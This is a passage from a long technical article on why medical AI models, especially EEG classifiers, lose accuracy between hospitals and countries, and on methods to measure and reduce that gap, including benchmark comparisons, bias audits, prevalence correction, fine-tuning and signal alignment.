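To build the shared population, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which hospital a patient came from. If the samples are of equal size, each patient's weight is proportional to the estimated chance that they came from the other hospital. Patients under 30 in Philadelphia get a weight of 0.8, and older ones get 0.2. The shared population is then half young and half old, and its error rate is 22.5% in Philadelphia and 27.5% in Rawalpindi. Of the 14-point increase, 9 points (4.5 for each hospital) come from the difference in age and 5 from something else.

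The "something else" may be biological, but it also includes the amplifier, the labels and every characteristic the researchers didn't measure. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts from census data whether people have a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the drop to a changed link between people's characteristics and employment. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

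The method also needs labelled patients from both hospitals and enough overlap between them. Overlap is a serious problem for EEGs. If x is the recording itself, the second model may identify the hospital almost perfectly, as Zare's classifiers did for the Greek and Korean datasets. Hardly any recordings from the two hospitals would then be similar enough to compare. Age, sex and reason for referral are safer choices for x, but they leave more of the drop unexplained. AUROC compares pairs of patients and can't be averaged over individuals, so the team would have to split the error rate instead.

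The balance between the two effects varies widely. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) studied a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model did worse on heart-failure patients, mainly because the patients were different. A model that predicts health insurance coverage fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because the relationship between coverage and income and other characteristics was different there. More data on the rarer kinds of patient might help in the first case, but the second would probably need new labels from Louisiana.

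Comparing overall accuracy between populations can miss a badly affected group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. This small drop could mean that accuracy is unchanged for 90% of patients but 20 points lower for the other 10%. The paper's method tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size.

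### Why benchmark scores mislead

Researchers often compare EEG models by their published benchmark scores, but two benchmarks can give the same model very different scores on the same people. Lahiri and colleagues compared EEG-Bench with EEG-FM-Bench on two datasets in which volunteers imagined moving parts of their body. Each task has four possible answers, so guessing scores 0.25.

| Dataset and benchmark | PRISM | REVE | CBraMod | LaBraM |
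|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI-IV-2a, scored by EEG-Bench | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| BCI-IV-2a, scored by EEG-FM-Bench | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| PhysioNet, scored by EEG-Bench | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| PhysioNet, scored by EEG-FM-Bench | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

On BCI-IV-2a, REVE came second in one benchmark and last in the other, while LaBraM did the reverse. LaBraM's score on the PhysioNet recordings differed by 24 percentage points, from no better than guessing to almost twice that. Lahiri and colleagues identify six choices behind such differences:

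- whether one person's recordings can appear both in the training data and in the validation data, which developers use to choose a version of the model
- whether the benchmark tests the version with the best validation score or the last one trained
- whether each input lasts three seconds or four
- how the software scales the signal
- which classifier sits on top of the model
- whether a score comes from the model's own developers or from a standardized test

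Using the same input length and the same rule for splitting participants removed the difference for CBraMod on BCI-IV-2a, but similar corrections didn't work for other models. EEG-Bench's looser split, which Lahiri and colleagues argue inflates its scores, can't be the main cause here, because seven of the eight scores are lower in EEG-Bench. The test participants are kept separate, so the overlap between training and validation participants affects only model selection, and may even favor an overfitted version.

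The Temple-trained networks lost about 20 points in Rawalpindi. If the American and Pakistani scores came from different benchmarks, that difference alone could produce an equally large drop. Lahiri and colleagues want benchmarks to keep the people in the training and test data strictly separate and to use the same scaling, input length and selection rule throughout. Zare's negative controls would also help check whether pretraining was responsible for a good score.

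Newer evaluations test conditions closer to those in clinics with little money. *A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models* (Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with few labelled examples and fewer electrodes. Across six datasets, foundation models improved results on tasks with long recordings, such as identifying sleep stages, but on short recordings much smaller models trained from scratch did about as well. The foundation models also performed poorly when electrodes were missing, which would matter in places that use cheap headsets.

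EEG-FM-Compass (Liu and colleagues) tested 12 open models on 13 datasets and found that linear probing was often insufficient and that larger models weren't necessarily better. One test adapted the model with a small amount of data from the person it would be used on. Another trained the model on everyone in a dataset except one person and tested it on that person, which shows whether it works on a new volunteer in the same laboratory. A benchmark could do the same with countries, by training on all but one and testing on the country left out.

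### Looking for shortcuts before training

Some problems are visible in the training data before anyone builds a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

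The tool calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or camera type. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a network can identify the attribute from the image or signal. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. If the disease affects the signal, the tool trains a separate network for each diagnosis, so the network can't identify the attribute just by detecting the disease.

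Utility measures how much knowing an attribute, A, reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, Y. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose engineers pool 1,000 Temple EEGs, half of them abnormal, with 1,000 from a Pakistani survey in which 2% are abnormal. The uncertainty about whether an EEG is abnormal is 0.83 bits without knowing its source and 0.57 bits with it, a reduction of about 31%. If both sources had the same share of abnormal EEGs, the reduction would be zero. G-AUDIT also adjusts the measure for chance.

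Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 skin images labelled benign or malignant. The year and the original image size had the highest combined scores, probably because they indicate the clinic or camera. Their utility was about 0.05 and their detectability almost 0.9, even after the software resized every image. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark with a similar link to the diagnosis and then reversed the link in the test images. AUROC fell by about 0.2, which is close to a worst case because a real shortcut is harder to detect than the mark and its link would rarely reverse completely.

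Skin colour had a utility of 0.000, so it wasn't a useful shortcut in this dataset. But G-AUDIT doesn't measure accuracy by group, so a model trained on the images could still work less well on dark skin. Doctors also have to judge the results, because an attribute such as age can be a legitimate clue to disease. The tool can check only recorded attributes. About half of the EEG datasets on NEMAR don't name the recording device, so G-AUDIT couldn't test whether the device was a shortcut in those datasets.

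### Choosing a measure of the gap

Once a team has results for each group, it has to decide how to summarize them. Suppose it tests three models on 900 ill patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| Model | Sensitivity, majority | Sensitivity, minority | Average over all patients | Worst group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 88% | 70% | 20 points |
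| B | 80% | 76% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Model A has the best average, because the minority barely affects the average. Model C has no gap between groups, but it is no better than model A for the minority and much worse for everyone else. A regulator that looked only for small gaps would approve model C, the worst of the three. A regulator that judged each model by its worst-performing group would choose model B, although model B misses 84 more patients in total than model A.

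The worst-group figure is also the most sensitive to chance. If ten groups each have 50 ill patients and the true sensitivity is 85% in every group, the worst group will typically score about 77%, and the gap between the best and worst groups will be about 15 points. A study with many small groups will therefore tend to report a large gap even when the model performs equally well in all of them, so these measures need confidence intervals even more than the average does.

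Some measures combine two kinds of error. Roy and colleagues use the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false-alarm rates. A value of 10 percentage points could mean that a model misses more ill patients in one group or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. They recommend choosing the main measure based on the decision the model informs. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because a delay can be fatal.

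The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The Temple-trained networks' drop of 0.195 in Rawalpindi measures how far the American result overstates performance in Pakistan. A hospital that could train its own model should care more about the 0.09 gap between those networks and locally trained ones. A hospital with neither the data to do so nor a neurologist should compare the imported model with no EEG screening.

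## Does training on more diverse recordings close the gap?

Adding recordings from new hospitals usually makes a model more reliable elsewhere. But no EEG experiment so far has shown that the improvement comes from including patients from new countries rather than from using new machines or more patients. The closest attempt compared versions of the EEG model PRISM pretrained with and without recordings from South Asian patients, and its most striking result comes from a test on only 20 people.

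### The PRISM experiment

Lahiri and colleagues work at IIT Mandi, an engineering university in northern India, and at NeuroDX, an Indian company. In March 2026 they reported pretraining two versions of a network with the same design and signal processing. They trained the narrow version on Temple and PhysioNet recordings, and the diverse version on the same recordings plus 4,170 hours from 9,663 patients at South Asian hospitals.

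PRISM is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording. Its encoder processes only the visible pieces of an EEG, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden pieces. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, and engineers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder. For the predictions to be accurate, the encoder has to learn what EEGs usually look like, including the quirks of the machines that recorded them. Lahiri and colleagues suggest that training on several makes of machine forces the encoder to separate brain activity from the effects of equipment. But the encoder could instead learn to recognize each machine. REVE learned from many sources, and its features still distinguished Zare's Greek and South Korean recordings perfectly.

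With linear probing, which keeps the pretrained model frozen, the narrow version led on four of six public benchmarks. With fine-tuning, the diverse version matched or beat it on five. Lahiri and colleagues suggest that the narrow version's features already suit the benchmarks because the recordings resemble its training data, while the diverse version needs fine-tuning to benefit from its broader training. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned versions were often within one or two percentage points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing only the classifier on top of one model moved its score on one task by more than 15 points.

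### The test on 20 patients

The gap between the two versions was much larger on a harder task, telling epilepsy from conditions that mimic it. The diverse version had a balanced accuracy of 60.7% and the narrow version 48.4%. The team used EEGs from the 200 Indian patients whose recordings it had promised to publish. These were recorded between seizures, when even specialists struggle to tell the difference, and a single routine EEG detects only about half of epilepsy cases.

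Only 20 of the 200 patients were in the held-out test set. If each patient counts as one observation, the 12.3-point gap amounts to two or three patients, and the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The diverse version's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 82%.

Both versions were tested on the same people, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not by enough. If the versions disagreed on three patients and the diverse one was right each time, that could still be chance, because two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. Dividing each EEG into many short stretches gives more scores to average, but it doesn't add patients.

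The narrow version also did no better than guessing, so there is no sign that it learned anything about this task. The diverse version would still misclassify about four in ten patients, too many for a clinic to rely on it.

The team could get a much more precise answer from the same 200 patients. It could divide them into ten groups of 20, fine-tune both versions on nine groups, test them on the tenth, and repeat until each group had been the test group once. The standard error would fall to about 3.5 points.

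Outsiders can't do this yet. The 200 recordings did not appear to be public as of early December 2026. NeuroDX, founded by PRISM co-author Siddharth Panwar, lists benchmark scores on its public page for *MANAS-1*, another EEG foundation model, but doesn't mention the dataset there. According to Rediff's *NeuroDx AI Brain Model Manas-1 Decodes Brain Activity*, the company has submitted MANAS-1 to the Indian government for evaluation, and approval would bring funding. NeuroDX therefore has a financial interest in showing that Indian data matter, which makes an independent test more valuable.

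### What else changed along with the patients

Even if the 12-point gap is real, it may not be due to population diversity alone. Besides a new population, the South Asian data added more hours of recordings, more people and new machines, and the test patients came from the same region.

Lahiri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate geography from recording equipment, and that the match between the added region and the test patients may have helped. They don't list the extra hours of recordings as a limitation, which is strange because they criticize comparisons between other EEG models for failing to distinguish more data from better data.

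Two control runs would separate most of these causes:

| Added to the narrow version's data | What is new |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| 4,170 hours from other Temple patients | People and hours |
| 4,170 hours from Western hospitals with other machines | People, hours and machines |
| 4,170 hours from South Asian hospitals | People, hours, machines and population |

The comparison between the last two rows would be the most informative. Each addition should match the South Asian one in the number of patients, their ages and the length of their recordings, and the Western hospitals should use the same makes of machine where possible. The 39 Polish hospitals that Poziomska and colleagues studied have more than enough recordings. If adding Western recordings raised the score on Indian patients as much as adding South Asian ones did, nationality would explain little of the improvement.

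The team should also test every version of the model on Western patients, some with epilepsy and some with conditions that resemble it. If the South Asian data improved results only for Indian patients, the model probably learned something about that population or its hospitals. If the data improved results for Western patients too, the gain more likely came from training on more varied recordings in general.

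### More people or more hours

In *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, Philipp Bomatter and Henry Gouk separated the number of people in the training data from the amount of recording. They use "participant diversity" to mean only the number of people, so a thousand patients from one Philadelphia hospital would count as more diverse than 500 from ten countries.

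They start from a result in learning theory. If a model trains on n people with m segments of EEG each, and people differ substantially, then the amount it overfits grows roughly in line with:

1/√n + 1/√(nm)

With 100 people and 40 segments each, the formula gives 0.116. Recording each person for four times as long lowers this only to 0.108, because the first term doesn't depend on recording length. Recruiting four times as many people lowers it to 0.058. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the model and the task, so experiments are needed to show which term matters in practice.

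Bomatter and Gouk trained networks on different numbers of people and different numbers of segments per person. For detecting abnormal EEGs at Temple and diagnosing dementia in Seoul, the number of people mattered most, and more data from the same people hardly helped. But in sleep staging, a network trained on 25 people with hundreds of segments each did as well as one trained on 400 people with five segments each. Everyone goes through much the same stages of sleep, whereas an EEG can be abnormal in many ways, and a small group of patients will show only some of them.

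Accuracy rose steeply between 25 people and several hundred, then levelled off. Near the top of the range, doubling the number of people by recruiting another 1,600 would add only about one percentage point. Most EEG studies include far fewer people than this. The paper cites a 2019 review of 154 studies, in which half of the datasets had fewer than 13 participants.

*Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes et al., 2026) reports similar experiments that included the Rawalpindi recordings. Training on four minutes from each of about 970 people gave roughly 90% of the improvement that the full recordings could provide. That is about 65 hours of EEG in total, so a hospital with little storage or staff time could contribute short excerpts from many patients.

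Another experiment by Mauricio and colleagues seems to contradict this preference for more people. It made little difference whether 20,000 segments of Rawalpindi data came from 154 people or 1,000. But they tested only one network and repeated each condition five times, so they could have missed a modest effect. *DIVER-1* (2025), a study of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, suggests balancing the number of people against the time recorded from each. When the total was fixed, adding people eventually stopped helping.

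These experiments took their training and test patients from the same datasets. A hospital in Lucknow can use the results to work out how many of its own patients to record, but not whether adding a thousand more patients from Philadelphia would help.

### Where extra hours stop helping

Foundation models use far more data, but their gains from extra hours of recordings can also level off. For *CSBrain* (2025), the gains began to level off after about 5,000 hours of pretraining data. *CodeBrain* (2025) kept improving up to 9,000 hours on two datasets but levelled off after 5,000 on a third. *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, which compares foundation models with older methods on brain-computer interface tasks, found no clear scaling law.

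*LaBraM at Scale* (2026), by researchers in Shanghai, is the largest test so far. They pretrained versions of LaBraM on up to 79,910 hours of recordings and fine-tuned them on 23 tasks. On the largest collection, the smallest model did best when pretrained on a fifth of the data, about 16,000 hours. Its average balanced accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 55.3% when it was pretrained on all the data. The researchers estimate that more data stops helping at about 22,000 hours for this model and 40,000 hours for one eight times as large. These estimates are rough because they come from 12 results and the runs with more data also trained for more steps.

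A model that gets better at filling in hidden parts of a signal doesn't always get better at the tasks it is later fine-tuned for. In one run, the pretraining error kept falling while average accuracy after fine-tuning dropped from 59.1% to 57.1%.

The content of the extra hours may explain part of the ceiling. The largest collection has about 30,000 hours more than the next largest, and nearly 90% of the increase comes from one set of intensive-care recordings. A small model might gain little from another 27,000 hours of recordings from comatose patients.

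### More hospitals and machines

The same project provides the best evidence that the number of sources matters. One of its collections has nine datasets, and 94% of the hours come from Temple. Another has 521 datasets from many laboratories and hospitals. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the 23 tasks after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Hours | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
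| Nine datasets, mostly Temple | 25,067 | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Half of the broad collection | About 24,800 | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| A tenth of the broad collection | About 5,000 | 54.5% | 55.0% |

With nearly equal hours of data, models trained on the broad collection did three to four points better than those trained on the Temple-dominated collection. Models trained on just a tenth of the broad collection also did better, with a fifth as many hours as the Temple-dominated collection. Longer training can't easily explain that result because, judging by the published batch sizes, the small model took roughly the same number of training steps on both datasets, and the larger one took far fewer on the broad data.

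A model pretrained on half of the broad collection also beat REVE, whose two versions scored 55.3% and 55.4% after pretraining on 92 datasets and 61,415 hours. REVE has a different design, so the number of datasets is only one possible reason. By contrast, PRISM used only a few sources and matched or beat REVE in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered just two datasets of imagined movement, and one appears to be the PhysioNet set used to pretrain PRISM.

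The broad collection's advantage may also come partly from including ISRUC, a Portuguese sleep dataset that is also among the 23 tasks. The Temple-dominated collection doesn't include it. Training on recordings from a laboratory's equipment can improve a model's results on that laboratory's data, even if the test participants weren't in the training data. Learning rates and signal preparation also differed between the two collections.

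A comparison of existing models gives weaker support. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten foundation models on 54 datasets. Models pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher, and the link was weaker for hours of recording and number of people recorded. But newer models ranked higher still, and ten models are too few to separate the effect of the number of datasets from that of other improvements.

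Training on more diverse data has a similar benefit for brain scans. *Convolutional Neural Net Learning Can Achieve Production-Level Brain Segmentation* describes networks trained on patients from one to 11 research cohorts to outline brain structures on MRI scans. The average overlap with the correct outlines rose from 0.969 with one cohort to 0.979 with two and 0.984 with 11, where 1 is perfect. The spread of the scores fell by seven-eighths, so very bad results became much rarer. Scores varied widely when networks were trained on only one cohort, regardless of how many people it contained.

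In sleep staging, *SLEEPYLAND* compared two versions of a model trained on different numbers of datasets. The version trained on more datasets did better on five of seven datasets that were new to both. It also had more data overall, so quantity may have helped. Another model, trained on a single American study, failed entirely on other datasets.

Developers therefore have good reason to collect recordings from many sites, but none of these experiments shows that the sites need to be in different countries. Ten hospitals in Ohio that each use a different kind of amplifier might provide much of the same benefit.

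### Ethnic diversity at a fixed size

The best-controlled test of how the pretraining population affects a model uses photographs of the retina. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, pretrained one model on 904,170 photographs from a London eye hospital and another on the same number from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. The Shanghai patients were all Chinese. Of the London patients, 46% were White, 19% Asian and 9% Black, and hardly any were Chinese. The team trained both models the same way, then used labelled images to adapt each to particular diseases.

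On Shanghai patients, the two models performed equally well in all 12 comparisons. On London patients, the London model was significantly better in three of 12, all for predicting stroke. In 24 comparisons on public datasets from several countries, each model was better in three, and the other 18 showed no clear difference.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the models within groups of London patients. Differences by ethnicity were minimal, even for White and Black patients, although the Shanghai model's training set was all Chinese. Age mattered more. Over half of the London photographs came from people over 70, compared with 4% of the Shanghai ones, which included many more people under 40. In one test of detecting eye damage from diabetes, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Adding artificial images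 of the underrepresented ages to the pretraining data reduced the imbalance.

The two sites also differed in cameras and in how many patients were ill, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity. Both models also got labelled examples from the population they were tested on, which may have made up for gaps in pretraining. The statistical tests measured how much results varied when the team reshuffled the training images, not how much they would vary with different patients. Still, the result agrees with the Mayo Clinic's ECG experiment, in which a model trained only on white patients ranked patients well in every racial group.

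EEGs could be different, but age is an obvious factor to check because the Rawalpindi patients were much younger than the Temple patients. Before collecting new recordings in Pakistan, developers could retrain the Temple networks with a larger share of recordings from young Americans and see how much the gap in Rawalpindi shrinks.

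## Can an existing model be adjusted to a new population?

Engineers can often adjust an existing model to a new population, and the easiest adjustments need no labelled recordings. These change only how scores are interpreted or where the threshold lies, so they help when a model ranks local patients well but scores them too high or too low. A model that ranks patients badly needs more training, usually on recordings that local doctors have labelled.

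### Correcting scores for a different prevalence

A well-calibrated score depends on how common the disease was in the training data and on how strongly the recording suggests disease. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

odds of disease = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often ill people produce such a recording than healthy people do. If it is the same in both places, engineers only have to replace the old prevalence with the new one:

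new odds = old odds × new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds

Suppose a model was trained at a referral clinic where 30% of patients were ill, and is now used to screen villages where 3% of people are. A score of 50% means odds of 1. Adjusted for the villages, the odds are 1 × (3/97) ÷ (30/70), or 0.072, which is a risk of about 7%. If the screening programme refers everyone with a risk of at least 10%, it should refer people whose original score is about 61% or more. Without the correction, it would refer some people whose real risk is below 1%.

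The formula needs one local number, the new prevalence, which may come from health records or a survey. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) explains how engineers can also estimate it from unlabelled recordings. In the first section's example of 100 imagined patients in Rawalpindi, the model gave scores of 86%, 57% and 17%, because half of the Temple training data was abnormal. The average score across all 100 patients is 39%. Engineers take this as a first estimate of the local prevalence, correct every score with the formula and average again, which gives 32%. Repeating the correction with each new estimate gives 28% next, and the estimate eventually settles at the true figure of 20%.

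This procedure assumes the scores were well calibrated at the original hospital, which is often untrue of neural networks. Alexandari and colleagues therefore first recalibrate the model on held-back data from that hospital. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a method that works even with badly calibrated scores. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 12.4% of villagers. If p is the share of villagers who are ill, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.124, so p is 3%.

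All these methods assume that only the prevalence has changed. If a new amplifier raises everyone's scores, engineers will mistake the rise for higher prevalence, and their correction will push the scores up further.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks by making some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test images. In the tasks with two possible answers, the correction reduced wrong decisions by a quarter on average. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the shifted test images. The team created the shift by choosing which images to include, so only prevalence changed. The benefit would probably be smaller in a move between countries, where other things would change too.

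Few developers seem to make this correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers that used the same datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) still describes the problem as insufficiently addressed.

### Moving the threshold

A hospital with some labelled patients can choose the threshold that gives the sensitivity it wants, without using the formula. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) tried this in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* with networks that detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They trained networks at each of four groups of English hospitals, used them at the other three, and aimed for a sensitivity of 85%.

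| Test hospitals | Sensitivity, original threshold | Sensitivity, local threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% |
| Oxford | 76% | 80% |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% |

As expected, AUROC didn't change. The Mayo ECG model in Pakistan seems a good candidate for a new threshold, since it ranked the women well but detected only four of the 18 with weak hearts. But 18 cases are too few to choose that threshold precisely.

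A hospital may not need labels to adjust a model if the problem is a new machine. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes software that matches the distribution of scores from a new scanner to that from the old one. For example, if the top 5% of scores start at 0.30 on the new scanner and at 0.55 on the old one, the software changes a score of 0.30 to 0.55.

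The method was tested on a breast cancer model. On scans from a Hungarian machine, the AUROC held up, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, rose from 0.30 to 0.65 after matching. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for the matching. On two other machines, this measure hardly changed, but matching restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

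Score matching assumes that the equipment changed and the share of ill patients didn't, which is the opposite of what the prevalence formula assumes. This was roughly true in the breast cancer study, where between 1.8% and 2.5% of images were positive at every site. But if a model flags 34% of patients at a referral clinic where 30% are ill, and engineers match the villagers' scores to the clinic's, the model will also flag 34% of villagers, although only 3% are ill. A move from Philadelphia to Rawalpindi changes both the prevalence and the equipment, so neither method is safe there without some labelled patients to check the result.

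### Fine-tuning on local recordings

Fine-tuning can improve how well a model ranks recordings. Khan and colleagues' deep network, which had failed in Rawalpindi when trained only on Temple data, reached 82% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.87 after fine-tuning on Pakistani recordings, compared with 77% and 0.84 when trained on Pakistani recordings alone. The shallow network gained no accuracy (71% versus 72%), but its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so it may have needed only a better threshold.

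A difference of five percentage points is about nine of the 185 test recordings and could be due to chance. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues repeated the experiment with at least five random starting points per network and found smaller gains. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Network | Adjustable weights | Rawalpindi data only: score in Rawalpindi | Temple, then Rawalpindi: score in Rawalpindi | Temple, then Rawalpindi: score at Temple |
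|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 2,018 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Shallow | 36,722 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Deep | 277,052 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| TCN | 456,502 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The largest gain, about 0.03, was within the usual variation between runs, and the smallest network got slightly worse. Pretraining at Temple helped mainly when there were fewer than 100 labelled Pakistani recordings. A hospital that already has 2,000 could do about as well by training its own model.

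The last column shows catastrophic forgetting, a side effect in which fine-tuning on new data makes a model worse on the data it first learned from. All four networks had scored 0.81 or 0.82 at Temple before fine-tuning. Training the three larger networks on both hospitals' data at once gave 0.72 to 0.74 in Rawalpindi and kept 0.81 at Temple. Joint training seems better for a developer who serves both places, but it requires the original recordings as well as the model.

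Fine-tuning helped more in Vietnam, though only in one of two cities. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) applied a COVID-19 network from Oxford at two Vietnamese infectious disease hospitals.

| Model | AUROC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only at the local hospital | 0.664 | 0.662 |
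| Oxford model, fine-tuned at the local hospital | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned at the other Vietnamese hospital | 0.656 | 0.653 |

Fine-tuning on data from Ho Chi Minh City worked as well in Hanoi as fine-tuning on Hanoi's own data. A hospital without labelled data might therefore be able to use a model from a similar hospital in the same country. The results are little evidence about the effect of ethnicity, because the Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and those without COVID-19 often had another serious infection. COVID-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from an injury such as a broken leg, and the Oxford model had learned from the easier kind of comparison.

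Some tasks need very few local labels. Amirshahi, Toosi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements*, trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, using a public ECG collection, and adapted it to a wearable device used at a hospital in Tehran. The network turns each recording into a short list of numbers. The method averages the lists from a few labelled examples of each diagnosis, and gives a new recording the diagnosis whose average is nearest to its own list.

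After adaptation on five minutes of labelled ECG from the Tehran device (about eight recordings), the network had an AUROC of 0.89. The abstract gives 0.82 for "just a few samples". A network trained from scratch on 90 minutes stayed below 0.80. When the team adapted a seizure detector from Temple to an Italian hospital, AUROC rose by a median of only 2.7 percentage points. The Tehran recordings came from a new kind of device as well as a new country, so the larger gain there may be mostly due to adapting to the device.

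### Aligning the signals

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the recordings to look more like its training data. The simplest example is re-referencing every channel to the average of all channels, but this doesn't remove differences caused by amplifiers or by how well the electrodes touch the scalp.

Covariance alignment goes further. The covariance matrix of a 19-channel EEG is a 19 × 19 table of how strongly each channel varies and how closely each pair of channels varies together. Engineers calculate a hospital's average matrix, M, and replace each patient's matrix, C, with:

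M^(−1/2) × C × M^(−1/2)

Every hospital then has the same average, and nobody has to label any data. With a single channel, this means dividing each patient's signal strength by the hospital's average.

The method can erase disease as well as differences in equipment. Suppose healthy people have a slow-wave strength of 10 and ill people 20, at both of two hospitals with identical machines. At hospital A 10% of patients are ill, and at hospital B 90% are. (The averages are geometric means, as the method requires.)

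| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Healthy patients after division | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Ill patients after division | 1.87 | 1.07 |

Before alignment, a threshold of 14 separated ill from healthy patients perfectly at both hospitals. After alignment, a threshold of 1.3 still worked at hospital A but missed every ill patient at hospital B.

Mellot, Collas and colleagues (2024), in *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data*, found the same problem with age. They used the HarMNqEEG recordings from nine countries to predict people's ages at sites that had supplied no training data. Some sites had much younger volunteers than others, so full alignment removed part of the age signal along with the effects of equipment, and the predictions were less accurate than with no alignment.

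The remedy is to align each site only partly, by replacing the exponent −1/2 with −α/2, where α is between 0 (no alignment) and 1 (full alignment). The value of α is chosen so that the average predicted age matches the site's true average age. In all five combinations of sites tested, this gave smaller errors than adding or subtracting the same number of years from every prediction. But this method requires knowing the site's true average age. For a diagnosis, the equivalent would be the local prevalence, which a hospital often doesn't know.

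Another option is to calculate the correction from healthy people of known age, as Li and colleagues did when they harmonised the HarMNqEEG sites. This keeps illness from affecting the correction, but a hospital would have to record healthy volunteers of every age on its own machine.

### Training for the worst-off group

The remedies so far adapt a model to one place. Developers would rather train a model that works everywhere, and two training methods, GroupDRO and DANN, are meant to achieve this. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to whichever group of patients currently has the largest errors. DANN adds a second network that is trained to identify a patient's group from the main network's features, and penalises the main network when the second network succeeds. This should leave features that don't differ between groups.

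*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GroupDRO and DANN with ordinary training across 3,456 chest X-ray networks trained on images from Boston. After ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping AUROC about the same. However, networks with more equal error rates for classifying X-rays as normal had less equal calibration.

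The team then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. The study covered 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, such as fluid around the lungs and age. In five of them, the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere.

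On average, DANN had smaller gaps than ordinary training at the new hospitals. Networks whose features held the least information about patients' age, sex or race also had smaller gaps there than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. The published P values are as low as 10^−117, which 42 comparisons could not produce, so the advantage is less certain than it looks. Only one of the outside collections, from Stanford, records race, so the study can't show whether fairness between racial groups carries over to another country.

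By contrast, Gupta and colleagues more recently found no consistent link between how clearly features revealed race and the size of the gaps. GroupDRO and DANN may therefore be worth trying, but the model would still need to be tested on each group at the new hospital. Both methods also need group labels, which most biosignal datasets lack. Developers of EEG models could use hospitals as the groups instead.

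### Federated learning

Many hospitals can't share their records, so a model can't be trained on their combined data in the ordinary way. In federated learning, hospitals share model updates instead. A central server sends the same model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients and returns the updated weights. The server averages these weights, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

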